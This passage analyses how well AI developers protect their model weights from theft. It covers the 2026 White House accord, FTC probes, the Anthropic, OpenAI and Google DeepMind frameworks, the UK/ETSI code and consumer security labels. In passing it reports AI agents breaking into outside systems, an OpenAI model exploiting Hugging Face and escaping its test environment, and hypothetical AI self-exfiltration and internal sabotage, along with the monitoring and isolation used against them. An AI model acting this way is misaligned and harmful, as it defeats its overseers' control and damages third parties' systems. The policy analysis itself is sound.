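1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the job of making sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
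3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes what they reveal.

None of the four layers mentions theft, model weights or insiders. The word "cybersecurity" does appear, but in a list of dangerous things that a model might help people do, next to biological and chemical threats. The most relevant promise is the one about models that hack. An AI agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would break that promise, but a human engineer who copied them would not. The 2026 accord therefore promises less about theft than the 2023 commitments, which at least required access limits and a search for malicious insiders.

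In other respects the accord improves on the 2023 text, adding an auditor and a role for the board. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* calls the auditing its most interesting feature, since banks and public companies have long relied on outside auditors so that managers aren't the only ones judging whether their own controls work. The article also points out that detailed government rules could quickly go out of date. A future version of the accord could keep the four layers and add the protection of weights to the list of controls.

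However, the accord doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit notes. It also sets no penalties, and no federal agency supervises the companies' compliance. If a company can choose its own auditor and the test, it has a reason to choose an easy one. An auditor complained about this in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them by doing less. The argument is sound, although auditors gain from rules that create demand for careful audits.

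Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they cannot see each other's servers, staff files or access logs. A company might notice that a competitor's model hacked a website, because the website's owner would complain, but it has no comparable way to notice that a competitor lets too many people copy its weights.

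Trump announced a federal task force on 4 October, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force met the signers on 3 December. Each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of the year. Each is also to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

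These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The controls in the December statement again concern models that access systems in unexpected ways. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force and oversees the agencies best placed to know about foreign attempts to steal weights, yet none of the milestones concerns theft.

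### When a false promise becomes a deceptive practice

Breaking a pledge carries no penalty of its own, but a company that lies about its security may break general consumer protection law. In America, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising stronger encryption than it provided, and Zoom settled by agreeing to run a security programme with regular outside assessments.

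In principle the same rule could cover a company that told the public it had an insider-threat programme when it had none. The case would be much harder to win than the one against Zoom, because whether a company is "appropriately secure" is more open to dispute than whether it uses encryption. A promise about the future also isn't false just because the company later breaks it. The FTC might have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept claiming to have honoured it. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. Somebody who pays for a chatbot cares whether hackers can read their conversations, but may not care whether a foreign government can run a copy of the model. Investors probably would, and securities law protects them separately.

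The day after the accord was signed, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards and some marketing materials, according to a source that Engadget cites in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

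The investigation followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and there is no sign that it concerns the theft of weights. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he wants to enforce existing law strictly but distrusts companies that use safety worries to lobby for new rules. This might make the FTC more willing to pursue a false claim about security, but the claim would have to be specific enough to prove false. A company is more likely to make such a claim in its own detailed security policy than in a one-page pledge.

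## Security promises in companies' own safety frameworks

Frontier developers tend to be more specific in the safety frameworks they write for themselves than in the pledges they sign for governments. Most frameworks require the company to have a stated level of protection in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced an early form of this idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks, including those of Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver, and lists the security of model weights among the parts they share.

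### How an if-then promise works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, set one of its thresholds at models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such models had to meet AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combined a standard against misuse by customers with a standard against theft of the weights.

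Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. If so, staff tested the model more thoroughly, using versions without its safety training because a thief could remove that training too. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was well below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, and either meet ASL-3 or find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither for security, it promised to delete the weights and to pause training any comparable model until it met the standard.

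The design lets a company spend the most on protecting the models that would do the most harm if stolen. Putting the burden of proof on the company also makes sense, since tests can easily miss something a model can do.

A company can wait until its chatbot goes on sale to add filters against misuse by customers, but it must protect the weights earlier, because somebody can steal them as soon as they exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) therefore requires security controls during development for a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level above that, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate security controls.

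An if-then promise is unclear if its condition is unclear. ailabwatch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could be met by a model that helps 0.01% of novices create a threat, or only by one that helps all of them. A company that finds the extra security inconvenient could choose the interpretation under which its model hasn't reached the threshold.

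The thresholds also don't cover every reason to steal a model. If a company bases its security on the risk of bioweapons, it may protect the model too little against a thief who wants it for hacking or to catch up in AI research.

### What the companies promise in late 2026

Anthropic's current policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It works alongside a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, the latter written to satisfy Californian and European rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, describes how that version changed the company's security standard.

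| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers stronger security | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" that the company defines in advance |
| Attackers in scope | Under ASL-3 as defined in 2025: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking | The governance framework names no class of attacker | For misuse risks, well-resourced attackers other than states |
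| Insiders | Under the same definition, only staff without access to systems that process the weights | Screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity | Extra measures against insiders, for misuse risks |
| Outside standard | RAND's SL4, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | RAND's SL2, with additions |
| Who checks | The chief executive and a senior officer; yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of risk reports in some cases | Internal and external assessments, including audits and attempted break-ins | Mostly the company itself |

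The outside standards in the table measure different things. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has an organised system for managing security risks. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's own controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful, but neither specifies which attackers a company should be able to stop, so a company could hold both and still lose its model weights to an intelligence service. RAND's security levels do specify the attackers, but RAND doesn't certify that companies meet them.

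Google DeepMind calls its new standard "Security Level 2+". The plus sign matters because RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats. However, Google DeepMind (2025) described the security levels in its framework as the minimum it recommends for the whole field, which is weaker than a promise about its own servers.

OpenAI gives the most concrete account of its controls. It says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access in detail, and uses controls such as approval by several people. An inspector could check these claims about present practice. But such controls can be in place and still work poorly. For example, requiring approval by several people stops little if the other approvers accept every request.

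Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how much a model would contribute to particular scenarios that could end in catastrophe, and Meta reviews it at least once a year. Theft matters less for the models whose weights Meta publishes. In August 2026, Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its more powerful model, within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). xAI's framework took effect on 30 June and covers significant risks from developing, deploying and releasing models such as Grok (xAI, 2026).

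None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers hacking. The 2025 version listed hacking as an ability to keep assessing but set no fixed threshold for it. A model dangerous only as a hacking tool would therefore trigger stronger protection for its weights at OpenAI, but not under Anthropic's written thresholds. The gap may be small in practice, since Anthropic already applies ASL-3 to its most powerful models because of their weapons-related capabilities.

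### How Anthropic's ASL-3 promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, listed specific security measures for ASL-3. In October 2024 the company replaced the list with a result it had to achieve and clarified which attackers it meant to protect against. This was arguably better, because a list of measures goes out of date, and a company can complete every item without being secure.

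Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding description of the security measures it planned. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake weight files to catch intruders, allow only approved software on employees' computers, and search its offices for listening devices. These measures, if carried out properly, would make theft much harder for both insiders and outsiders.

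By 2025, the standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It covered attacks by politically motivated hackers, organised crime, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It left out attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic and by about ten other groups with state-like resources. Anthropic also expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees to work in security or related areas, and planned independent tests by expert hackers.

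Anthropic made its promise about employees much narrower on 14 May 2025. Until then, its standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its safety framework excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic made the change in a footnote and described it as a minor revision.

The footnote's definitions make the change bigger than it sounds. It defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill, so the term includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. "Basic" insider risk comes from everybody else. The standard therefore no longer covered an engineer who worked with the weights every day, though it still covered a salesperson who tried to get at them. If someone like Linwei Ding, who copied Google's chip designs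 using his ordinary employee access, had worked on systems that held Anthropic's weights, the standard would not have covered him.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The bioweapons danger behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. It added that the relatively few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk. For the AI research threshold, it saw the main danger as an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't generally depend on theft.

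The first reason is partly convincing, since an employee who sells the weights to one buyer doesn't give them to thousands of amateurs. But posting them online does, and Meta's language model leaked online in 2023. A company can also fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it can't recall a leaked file. The small number of employees able to steal the weights isn't very reassuring either, since one is enough. The last reason seems inconsistent with the rest of the policy, which still required the ASL-3 standard against theft at the same AI research threshold.

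When the change took effect, all of Anthropic's models were still under the weaker ASL-2 standard, so Anthropic had narrowed the promise before it had to keep it for any model. It may have reviewed the standard closely because it expected to need it soon, and decided that the old wording was too demanding. Outsiders can't tell whether this was the reason or whether the company weakened the standard because it couldn't meet it.

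### What the 2026 rewrite kept

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its safety framework, published on 24 February, partly as a way to increase transparency and accountability. The new version separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Among its own plans, Anthropic still promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, and to report noteworthy changes and deviations in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

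Anthropic's current policy no longer contains the list of attackers, the staffing estimate or the promise to delete weights the company can't protect. According to its appendix, the company found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. On the roadmap page, Anthropic says it will keep its protections as rigorous as they are now, but can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers. No company could honestly guarantee that, but the old policy did at least state what would follow if the protection was not good enough.

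A larger change concerns theft by states. Version 2.2 would have required a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to meet, at minimum, a standard that protected its weights from state-level attackers. Version 3.4 recommends that the industry adopt protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at the comparable threshold. This recommendation would strictly limit the harm that insiders, even the chief executive, could do. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats.

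Anthropic argues that safety depends on every developer, and that if one company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This argument is weaker for theft than for other risks. Strong security protects a company's weights whatever its rivals do, though it achieves less if a thief can get an equally good model elsewhere. But strong security also slows research, so the competitive pressure Anthropic describes is real.

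Critics disagree about how bad this is. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. He sees almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The research group GovAI is milder. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

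One project on the roadmap was a small prototype of Anthropic's research systems under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside. In May the company moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to work on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) recorded that the company believed it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, having built prototypes and listed the controls it needed, though it had not focused on the matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

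This is more than most companies disclose, and the work sounds useful. Moving effort to ordinary improvements was probably sensible, because a company with an exotic prototype can still lose its weights through an unpatched server. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of those improvements by July 2027, but it redacts the details, so readers can't work out which attackers the improvements would stop.

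### What OpenAI did when a threshold came close

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. The rule for that level in its published framework was to halt further development until the company had specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it applied its strictest security to everything involving Astra and paused the many activities that didn't yet comply. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and continued. Separately, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

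Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the promise. The finding on Astra was preliminary, so the rule may never have applied. But OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and by that approach it should have stopped development until the new standard existed. OpenAI could reply that its new requirements were the standard. Under the framework, OpenAI's own leadership decides such questions, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee.

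The episode still counts in favour of if-then promises, because OpenAI reacted within weeks, which a legislature could hardly have done. OpenAI accepted real delays, and said its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to OpenAI, it had also added security controls in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold in biology.

Most of the August measures, however, were meant to stop OpenAI's models from breaking out of their test environments, after one of them exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI isolated the programs that its models run and monitored the models for signs of misbehaviour. Fewer measures addressed theft. These included stronger protection and encryption of the weights, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

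Some measures help with both problems. By November OpenAI was training its frontier models on clusters with no connection to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That also makes it harder for an outside hacker to copy the weights during training. It gives much less protection against an administrator with legitimate access, or against anyone once the company has copied the weights to the machines that serve customers. By contrast, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would not detect a person copying the weights.

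### What outsiders can check

The newest company scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that they had "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or clarity about who makes decisions. The institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, but urged it to reverse course on version 3.0.

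These findings are about how companies write and govern their policies, and they don't show whether anybody could steal the weights. The institute's favourable comments on Anthropic's tests for scheming don't show this either, because those tests are about how models behave.

Anthropic's arrangements for outside review have a similar gap. The company must commission a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information a safety researcher would consider important. It must also arrange a public or private review whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, and in a public review they may publish their disagreements. This access and freedom to publish are a good remedy for the secrecy that made the White House pledges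 so hard to check.

But Anthropic requires these reviewers to be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from breaking into computer networks. It may split a report among specialists, so a security expert could review the relevant part. Even then, the reviewer can judge whether Anthropic's written account of its defences is convincing, but has no right under the policy to try to get past them. The company also commissions a yearly outside review, which checks whether it followed its own procedures and expressly excludes the results.

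OpenAI's external assessments include attempted break-ins, which are better evidence of how well the company can resist theft than a review of documents. The strength of that evidence depends on which attackers the testers imitated and how far they got. A successful defence against a two-week test by a small firm would be weak evidence that the company could stop a state service with a hundred specialists and a year to work.

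### The cost of changing a promise

A company that can quickly rewrite its own rules can use that freedom to improve them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April, for instance, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Other changes involve a trade-off. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. With fewer readers, a spy among the staff is less likely to see the sensitive parts, but fewer employees can notice if the public version is misleading.

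The same freedom lets a company loosen a rule it finds inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible. The three-day delay did no harm, and the company deserves credit for reporting it. But a company that tests late may also be late to learn that a model needs stronger protection.

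A company also loses much less by openly changing a promise than by breaking it. If the company in the earlier invented example had promised the level of protection that would be best for society, it would gain by rewriting that promise as long as it lost less than about $209 million in goodwill. It would probably lose far less if it made the change in a footnote that few customers read.

Both companies have made their frameworks somewhat harder to change. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes them no later than the day they take effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its governance framework, presents important ones to two boards, and publishes the reasons within 30 days afterwards. Under OpenAI's process, weaker security rules could therefore be in force for up to 30 days before the public heard about them.

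## Security codes and product labels

With security codes and labels, an outside body sets the requirements, so a developer can't quietly rewrite them. A product that meets the requirements earns a visible mark. If customers prefer products with the mark, fines aren't needed to get developers to comply.

A security label works only if somebody writes a standard, the maker or a laboratory assesses the product against it, and an official body grants the label. Buyers must then favour labelled products, and makers must improve their products to win those buyers. For AI models, the standard now exists, but most of the other steps are missing.

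### Why buyers don't pay for security they can't see

Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, trace the poor security of smart home devices partly to a market for lemons. Suppose buyers would pay $120 for a secure camera and $80 for an insecure one, and half the cameras on sale are secure. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer about $100 for either. If a secure camera costs $105 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and stops selling them. The price then falls to $80 and only insecure cameras remain, even though buyers would pay $15 more than the cost of making a secure one if they could identify it.

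A label that buyers could trust would solve this, because the maker of the secure camera could charge $120. Morgner and colleagues point out that makers may not know how secure their own products are either, for instance because another firm designed the electronics. In that case, someone has to test the product before a label can mean much.

AI models have the same problem. A bank that rents access to a model can easily test the quality of its answers but can't see how many of the developer's employees could copy the weights.

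### What the UK code asks of a developer

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is one of the few official standards written for AI security. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Each contains provisions marked "shall" or "should", but the code defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A company that ignores the code breaks no law, and the code provides for no inspector or penalty.

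Several provisions could help against theft:

| Provision | What a developer is to do | Status within the code | Use against theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1 and 5.2 | Keep a full inventory of its assets, and track and secure them | Shall | Finds forgotten copies of the weights |
| 5.4.2 | Put "proportionate protections" in place where weights or training data could be confidential | Shall | Depends on what the developer considers proportionate |
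| 6.1 | Review its access controls and identify measures to secure its models | Shall | Could reduce the number of people able to copy the weights |
| 6.2 | Apply controls against attacks by customers, such as limits on how fast they can query a model | Shall | Slows attempts to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers |
| 6.3 | Keep development in separate environments, where people and programs get only the access they need | Shall | Makes theft harder for intruders and for some insiders |
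| 9.2.1 | Use independent security testers | Should | Finds weaknesses the developer missed |
| 9.4 | Check that a model's outputs don't let customers reverse engineer its secret parts | Should | Same as 6.2 |

These are sensible measures, but only provision 5.4.2 mentions weights by name, in a single sentence that doesn't specify which attackers the protections should stop. The code also doesn't mention vetting staff or looking for malicious insiders, which even the 2023 White House pledges did.

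The word "proportionate" leaves most of the decision to the company. Under another provision of the code, organisations that run AI systems should choose their controls with the cost in mind and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable when the company bears the whole loss, but when others would also be harmed, a company that counts only its own losses could honestly call far too little protection proportionate.

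The code is vague partly because it is written for everyone from individuals who adapt somebody else's model to the largest developers. A ten-person firm with a customer-service chatbot shouldn't have to defend itself against foreign intelligence services. The code is a decent minimum, but a minimum for everyone can't require much of the few companies whose models are most worth stealing.

### From a British code to a European standard

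The government always meant the code to become an international standard. On its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page, it announced that it would send ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, both the code and a guide to help companies follow it.

ETSI published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and then turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. According to its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. In *A world first* (2026), ETSI calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole life of an AI system.

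The sentence about weights stayed the same throughout. The standard is still voluntary, because a European Standard binds a company only if a law or a contract refers to it. But a customer in Paris or Warsaw can now write "EN 304 223" into a contract. ETSI also points to a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess an AI system against the standard, though nobody has built a consumer label on it.

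### Four labelling schemes

The established labels are for ordinary connected products, such as routers and cameras.

| Scheme | Scope | Who checks | Uptake and present state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme | Consumer smart devices; compulsory for Wi-Fi routers, otherwise voluntary | The maker declares compliance at levels 1 and 2; laboratories test the product at levels 3 and 4 | Running since 2020; 516 listings in early 2026 |
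| Germany's IT Security Label | Consumer devices and some online services, such as email; voluntary | The maker declares compliance; the federal cybersecurity office checks that the declaration is plausible and can test products later | Running since late 2021 |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Consumer wireless devices; voluntary | Private administrators, on the basis of laboratory tests | No administrator could grant the mark as of August 2026 |
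| CE marking under the EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most hardware and software that connects to a device or network; compulsory | The maker assesses most products itself; outside bodies assess some sensitive ones | Makers have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026; the main duties start in December 2027 |

Singapore has the most developed of the voluntary schemes. Each level adds a star and stricter checks, and buyers need only understand the number of stars. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* page lists three-year labels. Makers have applied for labels for more than 1,000 products since 2020, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Singapore and Japan cooperate on IoT security labelling*.

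It's hard to tell how much of this is due to buyers, because makers may want the label even if shoppers ignore it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Outlines Wholistic Plan to Strengthen Cybersecurity Framework* reports that routers must have at least one star and that the government intends to require two by 2027. The label also helps makers sell abroad. Since January 2026, Britain has treated labelled devices as meeting its own product-security law, under an agreement described in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*.

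Singapore judges the scheme by how many products have labels, whether products move to higher levels, and how many consumers know about it, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. A move to higher levels would suggest that makers are improving. None of these figures measures whether hackers break into labelled devices less often.

Other voluntary schemes have struggled. Finland ended its label in July 2025, according to a footnote in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*. The American mark has fared worse. When the White House (2025) launched it in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had conditionally approved 11 companies to administer it. One withdrew that August, and the lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December, according to a later FCC notice.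 UL Solutions left after the FCC's chairman investigated its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026).

In April 2026 the FCC chose a replacement, the non-profit ioXt Alliance. The previous administrator's recommendations were still under review, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). In August, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) added two more administrators but confirmed that none could yet approve a product, so companies still couldn't get the mark nineteen months after the launch. The administrators must first get accreditation, for which the FCC still has to set the standards and test procedures.

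The European scheme is a product law that uses the CE mark. A maker that breaks the main requirements will face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines make the scheme much stronger than the others, but shoppers can't use the mark to compare products, because every legal product in scope must have it.

### Whether any label covers an AI model

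None of the four schemes certifies that a developer protects its model weights. For example, a smart speaker with an AI assistant can get Singapore's label, but the assessment covers the speaker.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. It covers software, and it treats remote computing as part of a product if the maker designed it and the product can't work without it. The Act might therefore cover the servers that run the model behind a phone chatbot app. It requires makers to protect the confidentiality of data, and a lawyer could argue that this includes the weights. But the Act is about the security of products on the market, so applying it to a research cluster that holds an unreleased model would be a stretch. A service that customers use only through a website is mostly outside the Act.

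Existing AI certificates cover a company's management rather than its model. The best known is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, and Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. An auditor checks that the company has an organised system for managing AI, with policies, risk assessments and people responsible for them. Like an ISO 27001 certificate, it doesn't show that the company can stop a particular class of attacker. A certificate based on the ETSI standard would be more specific to AI security, but for model weights it could confirm only that the protections were "proportionate".

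### What buyers do when they see a label

Experiments suggest that people respond to security labels, at least on devices for their own homes. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 3,000 British adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary products. Each person saw two of four device types and one of seven labels. The products differed in price, features and whether they had the label.

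| Label | Odds of choosing a device with the label, relative to one without |
| --- | --- |
| Information label, good practices, with a security icon | 5.46 |
| Information label, good practices | 5.21 |
| Grade A on a scale from A to G | 3.56 |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
| Information label, poor practices | 2.09 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |

These are averages over the four devices. Better features multiplied the odds by almost 12, more than any label did, but the best labels still had a large effect. Even so, participants thought on average that there was a 43% chance that somebody could hack a device with a grade A.

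The result for the information label with poor practices was less encouraging. The label told people that the maker would soon stop supporting the device and would share their data with third parties, yet it doubled the odds that they would choose the device. Some participants may have taken the presence of a label as a good sign without paying much attention to its content. A company with mediocre security could benefit from the same habit.

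Morgner and colleagues asked more than 1,400 people in Germany to choose between imaginary cameras or weather stations. The length of time for which the maker guaranteed security updates accounted for 31% of the influence on their choices for cameras, at least twice as much as any other feature, including price. For weather stations, which people considered less risky, the guarantee accounted for 20%. But the prices ranged only from €100 to €160, and a feature looks less important in this kind of study if its values don't vary much, so price probably matters more in a real shop.

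People may also overstate what they would pay when no real money is at stake. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 180 Americans. Participants believed that one of their choices, picked at random, would decide which discount coupon they received for a new device, so an insincere answer could cost them money. In the second part, 50 of them compared versions of a $60 smart speaker. They were willing to pay about $34 more for one with the most protective label than for one whose maker disclosed nothing.

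That premium is surprisingly large, and there are reasons to discount it. Three of the label's five items were about privacy rather than security. The analysis also included only people who understood every item, which shoppers in a hurry often won't. In the first part of the study, participants agreed that a second login step was safer than a password alone but wouldn't pay extra for it, mainly because it's a nuisance.

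The same participants would pay about $23 more for a speaker with no security information than for one with the least protective label. Many assumed that a speaker without this information was about as secure as the rest of the market. Under a voluntary scheme, the maker of an insecure product therefore has a reason to disclose nothing. One of the researchers made this point in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) and recommended a mandatory label. Morgner and colleagues also wanted their label to be mandatory, so that a maker who guaranteed no updates would have to print that on the box.

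A label must also be simple. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 500 people, who at first expected the most detailed designs to help them most. After using the labels to compare products, they shifted towards designs that took less effort. A developer's defences are complicated, so a label simple enough to influence a buyer may leave out most of what matters.

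None of these experiments tested AI models or corporate buyers. They also measured buyers' choices, not whether makers then improved their products. Morgner and colleagues worry that a company that promises quick updates may even put less effort into security before release, because it can repair the product later.

### Certificates for insecure websites

A mark can also mislead buyers if the assessment behind it is poor. The best test of this comes from payment cards. Websites that take card payments must show their banks that they meet the card industry's security standard, and most do so with a questionnaire and a regular remote scan by a commercial service.

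For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws and bought or tried six of these scanning services. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of the flaws. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service told them to fix and asked for another scan, repeating this until they had a certificate.

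The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found 7. All six eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, between 7 and 25 of the 29. For example, all of them certified it while it accepted login details over an unencrypted connection.

The shop's logs show that the services tried to find some difficult flaws, sending up to 147,000 requests in a scan, but missed them. Other failures are harder to excuse. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could connect to the shop's database, which should have meant automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but four certified the shop anyway. Paying more did not guarantee a more rigorous scan, since one service charged $2,995 a year and another sold scans from the same system for $495.

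The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. This figure should be treated with caution because the researchers assumed that the sites had passed their scans, and because the most common serious flaw by far, found on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere. But 14% made the basic mistake of sending sensitive information without encryption.

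The study covers the weakest part of the card industry's checks, and two of the six services weren't on the industry's approved list. Larger merchants must also undergo on-site audits, which the researchers couldn't test. Even so, Rahaman and colleagues note that the retailer Target had been certified when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

Websites choose their own scanning service, which tempts them to pick a lenient one. Letting AI companies choose their auditors under the White House accord creates the same temptation. Morgner and colleagues warn that makers of smart devices might also choose lenient laboratories.

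### Why product labels fit weight theft badly

A product label describes what the buyer receives. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, while the weights stay on machines the customer never sees. A developer could let hundreds of employees copy the weights, and an accurate label wouldn't reveal this, because the product could still keep customers' conversations private and resist every attempt by users to trick it.

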